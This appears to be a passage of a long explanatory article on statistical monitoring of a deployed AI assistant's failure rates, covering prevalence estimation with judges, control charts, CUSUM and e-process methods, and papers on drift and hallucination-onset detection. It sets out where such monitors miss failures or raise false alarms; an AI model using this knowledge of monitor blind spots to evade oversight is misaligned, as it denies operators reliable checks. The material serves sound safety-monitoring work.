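$$\hat\pi = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{unlabeled}} + \overline{(y-\lambda g)}_{\text{labeled}}$$

Here $g$ is the cheap score, $y$ is the trusted label (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), bars are averages, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the score. With $\lambda=0$, the estimate is just the average of the labels. For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the score is badly biased. But the labeled conversations must come from the same traffic, so a new model needs new labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage here because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, its error rates can in principle carry over to a new model if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the old and new models.

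The score helps more when it tracks the labels more closely. The best choice of $\lambda$ reduces the variance by a fraction of up to the square of the correlation between the score and the labels. In glide's example, the correlation is 0.7, and 20 labels with the score are about as useful as 33 without it.

For rare failures and a yes-or-no flag, the squared correlation is roughly sensitivity times precision. With a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of one in six, the variance falls by only 13%. The best $\lambda$ is about one-sixth, which counts each flag as a sixth of a failure. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would make the variance about four times what it would be without the detector. With the last section's detector, whose precision was 0.094%, even the best $\lambda$ would reduce the variance by less than 0.1%. Prediction-powered inference with randomly chosen labels therefore works best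 for fairly common problems, or for detectors whose flags are mostly right.

### Failures that the detector never scores highly

The weighted sample of 10,000 conversations contained about 830 failures, almost all of them from the flagged half. The detector misses 5,000 of the 25,000 daily failures. On 78% of days, the sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations contains none of these, and the service estimates about 20,000 failures. On most other days it contains one, which stands for 20,000 conversations and raises the estimate to about 40,000. The estimates average the true number, 25,000, but hardly any single day's estimate is close to it. On a day with no missed failures in the sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 18,800 to 21,200 and exclude the true number.

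In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that direct labels toward the cases a model is least sure about, using real data on credit card fraud. Of 142,404 transactions, 223 were fraudulent, and the model gave 39 of those less than a 1% chance of being fraud. When only 2.5% of transactions could be labeled, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in 63–82% of runs, compared with 92% for both uniform sampling and prediction-powered inference with uniformly chosen labels. Wu and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation behind the intervals breaks down with so few frauds, and that directing labels away from the model's confident mistakes makes the problem worse.

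All three methods already reserved some labels for random conversations as a safeguard, spreading half of the selection probability evenly. Half of a budget of about 3,560 labels would include at least one of the 39 confidently missed frauds in only about 40% of runs. The random share has to be large enough to find the missed failures, which may take more labels than the budget allows when those failures are very rare.

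The Rogan–Gladen correction is even more vulnerable, because it takes sensitivity as given. If a service measures sensitivity only on failures that its own detector found, the measured value will be close to 100% however many others the detector misses. Zhang, Wang and Lei describe an extreme case, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flag rate is zero, the correction can't give a positive estimate, whatever the sensitivity.

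The judge behind that gate had recorded many of the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes counted as a failure. Weighting a sample by those notes would have sent reviewers to conversations that the gate had passed. The conversations came from a test program that favors difficult orders, so defects are probably less common among real customers.

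User complaints could serve the same purpose when the judge flags nothing. At Pinterest, prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports provide separate information. A service can raise the selection chance of any conversation in which the user complained and reweight the results as before.

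## How do control charts and cumulative sums detect a rise in failures?

Once a service can count its failures, it has to decide whether each day's count is unusually high. Factories faced the same problem a century ago. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s, when engineers there were trying to make telephone equipment more reliable. Many later methods were designed to fix the chart's weaknesses.

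### Shewhart's chart

A control chart plots each day's count against a line at the baseline, with one limit above the line and another below. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the baseline. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) derives them for counts from the Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \pm 3\sqrt{\lambda}$$

For the failure that happens 100 times a day on the imaginary service, the limits are 70 and 130. Any count above 130 raises a rate alarm. A count below 70 is also worth checking, since the detector may have broken.

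According to course notes from Auburn University, this rule produces about 27 false alarms in 10,000 points if the data follow a normal distribution. Half of those fall below the lower limit. The Poisson distribution has a slightly longer upper tail than the normal one, so a count above 130 happens by chance about once in 580 days.

A doubling raises the alarm the same day, but a rise of 10%, to 110 a day, takes 36 days on average to catch, because a count above 130 then has only a 2.8% chance of occurring on any given day. By then, more than a month of counts averaging 110 is overwhelming evidence of a rise, but the rule uses only one day's count at a time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls this "information loss". Shewhart's chart suits large, sudden jumps, and the paper also cites a proof that a version of it is the best possible method, for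 a given rate of false alarms, for catching a change at the moment it happens.

### Failures that happen less than once a day

A failure that affects one conversation in 500 million occurs 0.2 times a day on average on the imaginary service. The upper limit is $0.2+3\sqrt{0.2}$, or 1.54, so two or more failures in one day raise an alarm. This produces a false alarm about every 57 days. Requiring three failures stretches that to about 870 days, but the alarm then takes 126 days on average to come after the rate doubles. Because counts are whole numbers, no daily limit gives a result between these two.

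Quality Digest gave a similar example in 1996, about chemical spills that averaged 0.145 per period. A single spill in a period was about seven times the average but still fell below the limit of 1.29. The article recommended measuring the days between spills instead, because each new spill then gives a new estimate of the rate. For example, two spills 322 days apart correspond to a rate of 1.13 a year.

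Charts of this kind come in two main forms. A G chart plots the number of opportunities between events (here, conversations), and a T chart plots the time. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* applies both to 2,193 births, 16 of which involved a dangerous lack of oxygen. With $\bar x$ as the average number of births between cases, the limits on the G chart are

$$\bar x \pm 3\sqrt{\bar x(\bar x+1)}$$

The square root is always a little larger than $\bar x$, so the lower limit is always negative and is set to zero. A run of 518 births without a case would signal an improvement, but no gap is short enough to signal a deterioration. On the imaginary service, the chart would signal an improvement after 20 days without a failure but would not signal anything after two failures a minute apart. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* therefore recommends using a gap chart alongside an ordinary one.

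The service could instead set a lower limit based on the probability of a short gap. If two failures within 36 minutes raise an alarm, false alarms come about every 1,000 days. This rule is slow to detect a rise because one short gap is weak evidence of a higher rate. *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* (Woodall, 2006) describes a better rule, the sets method, which Chen proposed in 1978 for birth defects. It raises an alarm when several gaps in a row are all shorter than some limit. The table compares the four rules for a failure whose rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 a day.

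| Rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a doubling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two failures in a day | 57 | 16 |
| Three failures in a day | 870 | 126 |
| One gap under 36 minutes | 1,000 | 250 |
| Five gaps in a row under 2.4 days | 1,000 | 66 |

All of these figures assume that failures are independent. According to SAS's software manual *The RAREEVENTS Procedure*, gap charts are unsuitable for clustered events such as cases of a contagious disease. AI failures can also cluster. A user who causes a failure and repeats the prompt ten minutes later would set off the 36-minute rule, even if the failure were no more common than before. Counting users instead of failures avoids this, unless the user posts the prompt online and others copy it.

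### Counts in the millions

Large counts cause the opposite problem. For the detector that produces a million flags a day, with a Poisson standard deviation of 1,000, the control limits are only 0.3% above and below the baseline. If people write more fiction at weekends, and this raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.01%, the detector produces 10,000 extra flags a day. This is ten standard deviations above the baseline, so the chart raises an alarm every weekend.

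This extra variation, called overdispersion, also affects smaller counts. In the earlier example, where about 20 users a day each cause five failures, the count exceeds the limit of 130 about every 13 days instead of every 580.

In 2002, the quality engineer David Laney proposed measuring the extra variation and widening the limits to match. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* sets out the calculation for a proportion $p_i$ based on $n_i$ cases. The ordinary standard deviation is $\sigma_i=\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)/n_i}$. Each point becomes a standardized score, $z_i=(p_i-\bar p)/\sigma_i$. The next step averages the absolute differences between successive scores and divides by 1.128, which is what that average would be if the ordinary model were right:

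$$\sigma_z=\frac{\text{average of }|z_i-z_{i-1}|}{1.128}$$

The new limits are $\bar p\pm3\sigma_i\sigma_z$. Laney points out that if the data are binomial, the new chart is the same as the old one.

The worked example uses 20 weeks of data from emergency departments in England's health service, which received about 280,000 patients a week and saw 95.3% of them within four hours. The ordinary limits are 0.12 percentage points either side of that average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. For these data $\sigma_z$ is about 10.6, so the widened limits are about 1.3 points either side, and every week falls inside them.

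Wider limits stop the false alarms but make the chart less sensitive. If $\sigma_z$ were 10 for the imaginary service's flags, the limits would be 3% above and below a million. Since there are only about 940 true flags a day, the number of real failures could rise thirtyfold before the chart reliably signaled a change. Some of the variation is predictable. Comparing Saturdays with other Saturdays removes the weekly cycle, whereas Laney's factor treats the cycle as noise. It seems better to model the patterns the operators understand and widen the limits only for the remaining variation.

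### The Poisson CUSUM

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method for combining evidence from many days. It adds up the evidence of a rise in failures and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

The evidence is a likelihood ratio. Let $r_0$ be the baseline number of failures per day, $r_1$ a higher rate that the service wants to detect, and $x$ today's count. The Poisson formula gives the probability of $x$ under each rate, and dividing one by the other cancels the factorials:

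$$\frac{r_1^x e^{-r_1}/x!}{r_0^x e^{-r_0}/x!}=\left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^x e^{-(r_1-r_0)}$$

If the days are independent, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The logarithm of today's ratio is $x\ln(r_1/r_0)-(r_1-r_0)$. The CUSUM is

$$S=\max\left(0,\;S_{\text{previous}}+x\ln\frac{r_1}{r_0}-(r_1-r_0)\right)$$

and it raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a threshold.

Suppose the baseline is 10 failures a day and the goal is to detect a rise to 15. Since $\ln 1.5$ is 0.405, a day with $x$ failures adds $0.405x-5$ to the sum, so a count of 13 or more raises the sum and a smaller count lowers it. In this invented run of data, the true rate rises from 10 to 15 at the start of day 4, and the threshold is 6.91.

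| Day | Failures | Evidence that day | CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 8 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | +1.49 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 13 | +0.27 | 1.76 |
| 6 | 18 | +2.30 | 4.06 |
| 7 | 14 | +0.68 | 4.73 |
| 8 | 17 | +1.89 | 6.63 |
| 9 | 15 | +1.08 | 7.71 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth day at the higher rate. No day in the table reached Shewhart's limit, which is 19.5 for a baseline of 10. The CUSUM was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the rise began on day 4. This estimate requires no separate calculation. As Xie and colleagues explain, the value of the CUSUM is the log-likelihood ratio for the starting date that best fits the data.

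Some people find the chart easier to read in units of failures. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, use an equivalent form that subtracts a reference value from each count:

$$k=\frac{r_1-r_0}{\ln(r_1/r_0)}$$

Here $k$ is 12.33, and the alarm comes when the accumulated excess over 12.33 a day reaches about 17 failures.

Without the reset at zero, a long quiet period would make the chart very slow to detect a rise in failures. At the baseline rate the evidence averages −0.95 a day, so after 100 ordinary days the sum would be around −95. At the higher rate it climbs by only 1.08 a day, so it would take almost three months to get back to zero. Woodall notes that medical researchers call this problem "credit" and industrial statisticians call it "inertia". It is especially serious in a safety monitor, because an assistant with a good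 record could get much worse before the chart raised an alarm.

### Average run length and detection delay

Any threshold will eventually produce a false alarm if the monitor runs for long enough, so Woodall argues that the usual error probabilities are the wrong way to describe a monitor. The better measure is average run length, the mean time a monitor runs before its first false alarm when nothing has changed. False alarms arrive more or less at random, so a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 days has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 days. A service that runs 1,000 such monitors will get about one false alarm a day.

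Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both the average run length and the delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples, which is far too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, their CUSUM raised the alarm 60 samples after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have caused a false alarm at sample 112. (The 60 was lucky. Starting from zero, the average delay at a threshold of 2 is about 250 samples.)

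Page designed the CUSUM as a practical tool and did not prove that it was the best one. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) trace the later theory in *Quickest Change Detection*. In 1971, Gary Lorden defined the delay as the average delay for the worst possible time of change and the worst possible data before it. He proved that as the average run length grows, no method can have a substantially shorter delay than the CUSUM. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any required average run length. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, which for a count of failures means knowing both $r_0$ and $r_1$.

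The theory also gives a simple estimate of the delay:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{\text{information per day}}$$

The information per day, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, is the average evidence that one day provides after the change. For Poisson counts it equals $r_1\ln(r_1/r_0)-(r_1-r_0)$. The numerator is the natural logarithm of the desired average run length, because setting the threshold at that value guarantees at least that run length. The 6.91 used earlier is the natural logarithm of 1,000.

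| Rise in failures per day | Information per day | Delay from the formula | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 to 110 | 0.48 | 14 days | 11 days |
| 10 to 15 | 1.08 | 6 days | 5 days |
| 1 to 2 | 0.39 | 18 days | 12 days |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.08 | 89 days | 42 days |

All of these delays are approximations. The formula is accurate only for very long run lengths, and the threshold it assumes is too high. For the rise from 10 to 15, the real average run length would be several thousand days. An operator can use simulation to find a lower threshold that gives 1,000 days. The last column estimates the delay at this lower threshold, using a finer approximation that allows for the resets. For the rarest failure, the tuned CUSUM takes 42 days to detect a doubling, compared with 66 for the sets method at the same average run length.

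The delay depends on the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the numerator, or about two days for the rise from 10 to 15. A detector that misses a random half of the failures, however, halves the information and so doubles the delay.

False flags delay detection even more. If the million flags a day followed a perfect Poisson distribution around a known baseline, a CUSUM would, by the formula, detect a doubling of real failures in about 16 days. If the standard deviation were ten times the Poisson value, the information would fall by a factor of 100, and the delay would be more than four years.

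### Choosing the rates

Whoever sets up the CUSUM must choose $r_1$ before knowing how large the rise will be. A chart designed for a rise from 10 to 15 detects a rise to 20 in just over two days. It takes roughly two months to detect a rise to 12, because the evidence then averages −0.13 a day. The sum tends to drift back toward zero, and the alarm comes only when a run of high counts carries it over the threshold. It makes sense to set $r_1$ at the smallest rise that the service's operators would act on, or to run two charts with different values.

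Errors in the baseline are a more serious problem, because even a small one can greatly change the false alarm rate. Suppose the service measures its baseline over 30 days and gets 10 failures a day when the true rate is 10.6. That is an ordinary error, about one standard error. Yet a chart tuned for an average run length of 1,000 days would then give a false alarm after about 280 days on average.

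Heidema and colleagues studied this problem for small counts, with disease surveillance in mind. They simulated charts with a planned average run length of 150 periods and baselines of 0.1, 1 or 10 events per period. In every setting they simulated, the actual average run length had a 40–60% chance of being shorter than planned. More data helped little when events were rare. With a baseline of 0.1 and 1,000 periods of past data, the average run length still varied from one simulated baseline to another by 44% of its mean. If the past data contain no events, the estimated baseline is zero and the chart raises an alarm at the first event.

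They solve this by raising the threshold so that the average run length is at least the planned value with a chosen probability. The higher threshold slows detection, but they recommend using existing knowledge of the baseline to recover some of the speed. An AI service may have to accept this slower detection, since few models stay in use unchanged for 1,000 days.

### EWMA and Shiryaev–Roberts charts

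An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also pools evidence over time. Each day, the new average is a fixed fraction $w$ of today's count plus $1-w$ times yesterday's average, so the influence of old counts fades. With $w=0.2$, the standard deviation of the average is eventually a third of the daily count's. For a baseline of 10 failures a day, this lowers the three-standard-deviation limit from 19.5 to about 13.2. If the rate rises to 15 a day, the expected average exceeds that limit on the fifth day.

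The EWMA detects small shifts about as well as the CUSUM, and it is easy to explain because the plotted line estimates the current failure rate. But it has no reset, so a run of unusually low counts just before a rise delays the alarm. Woodall found that people who monitor health care rarely used the EWMA and much preferred the CUSUM.

The Shiryaev–Roberts chart starts from the same likelihood ratio as the CUSUM. If today's ratio is $L$, the update is

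$$R=(1+R_{\text{previous}})\,L$$

The CUSUM uses only the starting date that fits the data best, whereas $R$ adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates. Its threshold is easy to set. When nothing has changed, $R$ grows by one a day on average, so a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 days. (E-processes, which stay valid however often anyone checks them, are a related use of likelihood ratios.)

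On the data in the CUSUM table, $R$ passes 1,000 on day 8, a day before the CUSUM's alarm. This doesn't show that the Shiryaev–Roberts chart is faster in general, because it is a single invented example and the two thresholds don't give exactly the same run length. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the Shiryaev–Roberts delay is within a constant of the best possible under Moshe Pollak's measure, which is less pessimistic than Lorden's. For most services, the choice between these charts probably matters less than getting the baseline right.

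### Should language models be monitored like factories?

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Yao Xie (2026) argues that keeping a deployed language model trustworthy is a problem of statistical process control, the field that grew out of Shewhart's charts. Testing before release may show that a model's behavior is acceptable at that time, but later its users and the documents it retrieves change, and developers update the model. For a deployed system, Xie asks whether its behavior has changed rather than whether one particular answer is good.

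In the proposed procedure, the operator scores each completed interaction for some property, such as whether the model refused or the user corrected it. The operator then estimates how the score behaves in normal conditions and applies a rule like the CUSUM to detect a lasting departure from that behavior. An alarm could lead to human review, a switch to a fallback, or the suspension of one feature. It could also mean that older guarantees about the model's accuracy no longer hold and that the operator has to establish them again.

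Xie acknowledges that conversations don't satisfy the textbook assumptions. A user's next prompt depends on the last response, and tools and feedback create further dependence. Xie therefore suggests looking for changes in how the score behaves given everything that came before. This is sensible, but it requires a model of normal behavior that includes this dependence. The paper, a short discussion piece, doesn't build one or test a monitor on real traffic. It cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate when AI agents learn or drift after deployment. The argument for borrowing the methods is strong, but it remains unclear how closely their actual false alarm rates would match the theoretical ones.

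### Detecting the start of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the same theory within a single response. The change to detect is the moment when a language model starts making things up, and time is measured in tokens. Each alarm flags one response rather than a rise in the failure rate.

The test data were 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Of these, 943 contained at least one such passage. The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, including the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. Itkin adjusted every detector to the same average run length, 100 tokens between false alarms, and then measured the detection delay.

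An ordinary CUSUM requires knowing the distribution of the measurements before and after the change. Itkin first assumed simple normal distributions, which fit badly and gave a detection delay of about 41 tokens. The "learned CUSUM" replaces the likelihood ratio with the output of a neural network that processes the tokens in order and is trained to recognize hallucinated ones. It subtracts a reference value from each of the network's scores before adding them up, so that truthful text lowers the sum.

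| Detector | Delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear model, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Neural network, no CUSUM | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM was the fastest, but it also caught the fewest hallucinations, and a detector that catches only the obvious cases tends to look fast. When Itkin assigned each miss the longest possible delay, the figures rose to 56–66 tokens.

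Most of the improvement over the linear model came from better scores. Moving from the linear model to decision trees saved 12.9 tokens, and adding up the trees' scores with a CUSUM saved another 4.5. The neural network's further gain was small enough to be due to chance. A service with a poor detector can therefore expect to gain more from improving the detector than from choosing a more sophisticated chart.

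Itkin also used the formula above to calculate a theoretical minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, which is $\ln(100)/3.5$, because the measurements contain an estimated 3.5 units of information per token. The network's score captured only 0.78 units per token, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half of what Itkin observed. The minimum is rough, as Itkin acknowledges, because it treats neighboring tokens as independent and relies on a simple model of the measurements. The formula is also least reliable for run lengths this short.

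An average run length of 100 tokens is far too short for most uses. The responses averaged about 120 tokens, so a detector at this setting would raise more than one false alarm per truthful response. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 responses would require an average run length of 120,000 tokens. At 0.78 units of information per token, the formula gives a delay of 15 tokens, which is longer than the average hallucinated passage in these data (about 11 tokens).

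## How can a monitor check the data continuously without raising too many false alarms?

Every control chart eventually gives a false alarm. Repeating a significance test every day also makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of signaling a rise, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each new test.

### Repeating a 5% test

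If each day's test uses only that day's data, the chance of no false alarm in 10 days is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Tests on a running total share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly. The last column of the table shows figures from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, for researchers who repeatedly compare two equally good treatments as results from more patients come in.

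| Number of 5% tests | Chance of a false alarm, new data each time | Chance of a false alarm, running total |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% |

The last column also reaches 100% with enough tests. Once a data set has grown tenfold, the old data make up only a tenth of it, so the test has an almost independent chance of raising a false alarm.

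People often repeat tests like this. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates a survey with no real effect and tests at the 5% significance level after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. About 35% of the simulations gave a false positive. AI monitoring has the same problem. In *Who Drifted* (2026), an uncorrected rolling test gave false alarms on 67–75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

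Pocock's solution is to make each test stricter. Someone who plans 10 tests can run each at about the 1% level and keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an example, five planned tests would each have needed a p-value below 0.0158. The last test's p-value was between 0.0158 and 0.05, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. This method requires choosing the number of tests in advance, which is impossible for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

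### Wald's two thresholds

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which factories used for quality control during the Second World War, allows a check after every observation. Suppose a judge on the imaginary service reads 1% of the traffic, or a million conversations a day, and makes no mistakes. The baseline is one failure per million conversations, and the service wants to know whether the rate is really two per million. After $k$ failures in $m$ million conversations, the Poisson likelihood ratio is

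$$2^k e^{-m}$$

Each failure doubles the evidence for the higher rate, and each million conversations multiplies it by about 0.37.

Wald's test continues until the ratio crosses one of two thresholds. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing a real rise. The test ends in an alarm if the ratio reaches about $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, and in a finding that the rate is at the baseline if the ratio falls to about $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 1% and $\beta$ at 10%, the thresholds are 90 and 0.1. The test takes about 10 million conversations on average if the rate is high and 7 million if it is at the baseline. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 19 million. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates has a smaller average sample size in either case.

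*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that Wald's test never became popular in clinical trials because it might never end if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. This overstates the problem. With independent observations the test always ends eventually, and in this example the worst average, at a rate of about 1.44 per million, is only about 15 million conversations. But there is no fixed limit on how long any one test can take, which makes a trial hard to plan. (Vaccine surveillance uses a "maximized" version that doesn't require choosing the higher rate in advance.)

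A monitor has a different problem with the test, which ends once the ratio falls to the lower threshold even though the failure rate could still rise the next day.

### Betting against the baseline

Removing the lower threshold gives a test that can run forever. Ramdas and colleagues explain such tests as a betting game. A bettor starts with \$1 and repeatedly bets that failures are more common than the baseline, at odds that would be fair if the baseline were true. If the bets are on a rate of two per million, the bettor's wealth after $k$ failures in $m$ million conversations is the likelihood ratio, $2^k e^{-m}$.

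| Failures in a million conversations | Chance at the baseline | Wealth multiplied by |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.47 |
| 3 | 6% | 2.94 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 5.89 or more |

At the baseline rate, the bettor loses money on about three-quarters of the rounds, but occasional large wins make the average multiplier exactly 1. An e-process is a running wealth of this kind that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the baseline is true, its average is at most 1 no matter when the bettor decides to stop.

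Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a bettor in a fair game is unlikely ever to become rich. Under the baseline,

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha)\le\alpha$$

To see why, suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching \$100. If the chance of getting there were more than 1%, the average wealth at stopping would be more than \$1, and the game wouldn't be fair. An alarm set at \$100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if someone checks after every conversation for years. In this example the true chance is about 0.8%, because the wealth tends to jump past \$100 instead of landing exactly on it.

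If the rate is two per million from the start, the logarithm of the wealth grows by $2\ln 2-1$, or 0.386, per million conversations. It needs to reach $\ln 100$, or 4.6, so detection takes about 12 million conversations, or 12 days of the judge's sample.

The bettor has to choose which rate to bet on. The likelihood ratio gives the fastest average growth in log wealth when the alternative is right, but a bet on two per million loses money in the long run if the true rate is below about 1.44 per million. One solution is to split the starting dollar between bets on several rates. With four equal bets, the best one has to grow to 400 times its stake to reach \$100 by itself, which adds less than four million conversations to the delay in detecting a doubled rate. Another is to estimate the rate from past data before each bet, but Ramdas and colleagues warn against doing this naively. If no failures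 have occurred yet, the estimated rate is zero, and a bettor who trusts it is "betting the farm", as they call it, and will lose everything at the first failure.

### When is the bet fair?

Operators don't need to know the exact baseline rate. The bet on two per million breaks even on average when the true rate is one per million and loses money on average when it is lower, so the 1% guarantee holds for any rate up to the baseline, even if the rate varies below it. Operators who are unsure of the baseline can set a cautiously high upper limit, but small rises will then be harder to detect.

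The observations don't have to be independent either, but the failure rate must stay at or below the baseline given everything that has already happened. Clustered failures break this condition. Suppose failures still average one per million, but each user who finds a way to break the assistant causes five in a row. Each such user multiplies the bettor's wealth by 32, raising the chance of a false alarm from 0.8% to about 32%. As with control charts, counting users instead of failures avoids this problem.

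### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a range of plausible rates that is updated as data come in. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout monitoring, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only for a single check.

The range of plausible failure rates comes from the same betting game. Each possible rate has its own bettor, who bets that the rate is wrong. When a bettor's wealth reaches \$20, that rate is removed from the range. By Ville's inequality, the bettor against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching \$20.

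Suppose the judge has found 30 failures in 30 million conversations. The ordinary 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.67 to 1.43 per million. A confidence sequence runs from 0.54 to 1.68, about 50% wider, when each bettor spreads the starting dollar over many alternative rates following an exponential distribution with a mean of one per million.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reports a similar loss of sensitivity on real data. In a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while confidence sequences excluded it for 20. On the simulated survey with no real effect, the paper's anytime-valid test kept false positives below 5%. Software companies have found this tradeoff worthwhile for comparing versions of a web page. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj,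 Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that Adobe released so that its customers could monitor such experiments continuously.

### Restarting the bettor

The 12-million-conversation delay applies only if the rate was high from the start. If the first 30 million conversations are normal and contain 30 failures, the bettor's wealth falls to $2^{30}e^{-30}$, or about a hundredth of a cent. If the rate then doubles, the bettor needs about 24 million conversations to get back to \$1 and another 12 million to reach \$100. After 1,000 normal days, getting back to \$1 would take more than two years.

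The CUSUM avoids this inertia by resetting at zero. In betting terms, the bettor starts again with a new dollar whenever the wealth falls below \$1. The monitor can then react quickly at any time, but Ville's inequality no longer applies, because a bettor with an unlimited supply of new dollars will eventually reach \$100 by luck.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe a method that still guarantees a minimum average run length. A new bettor arrives with \$1 at every step, and the monitor adds up everyone's wealth. With Poisson counts, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts chart, so an alarm at a total of \$1,000 again guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 steps. Tracking only the richest bettor instead gives the CUSUM.

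Shin and colleagues' contribution is to allow any e-process in place of the likelihood ratio, with the same guarantee, so the service doesn't have to know how its data are distributed. Suppose a judge grades conversations from 0 to 7, and in normal traffic the grades average at most 0.1. For a grade $x$, a bettor can multiply the wealth by

$$1+\lambda(x-0.1)$$

with $\lambda$ fixed between 0 and 10. The average multiplier is at most 1 whatever the distribution of the grades, provided that their average, given all earlier conversations, stays at or below 0.1.

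The e-detector paper includes an example using the scoring margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. The margins varied too much from season to season to fit a simple model, so the example assumes only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that a weak team's average was −1 or lower. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the e-detector signaled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

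### A limit on any false alarm, or on how often they happen

An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while an e-detector limits how often false alarms happen and is certain to raise one if it runs long enough.

A monitor can restart and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm if the bettors share a single dollar. For example, the bettor who arrives on day $j$ could receive $1/(j(j+1))$ of it, and these shares add up to \$1. But later bettors start with less money, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, as Shin and colleagues point out. The table gives approximate delays for the same doubling, in days of the judge's sample.

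| Method | Guarantee | Change at the start | After 30 normal days | After 1,000 normal days |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One bettor | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | 12 | 36 | 806 |
| Bettors sharing \$1 | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | 14 | 30 | 48 |
| E-detector | At least 1,000 days between false alarms on average | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The e-detector's delay stays the same however long the traffic has been normal. The delay figures are estimates, but Shin and colleagues' formula gives a proven upper limit of about 25 days for the e-detector's average delay. The e-detector seems the best choice for a permanent monitor, whose operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm. The stricter guarantee makes more sense if a single false alarm would have serious consequences, such as automatically withdrawing a model.

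### E-valuator

E-processes can also help flag individual conversations or agent runs. A verifier is a model that scores an agent's work after each step, so a monitor that reacts to any low score in effect repeats a test at every step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into a rule that limits the share of successful runs wrongly flagged.

Accurate scores alone don't guarantee this limit on false alarms, as Sadhuka and colleagues show with an invented example. A verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. If a monitor flags every run whose chance of success is below 1%, it will flag about half of all successful runs, because 495 of the 995 successes expected in 100,000 runs are in the low-scoring group.

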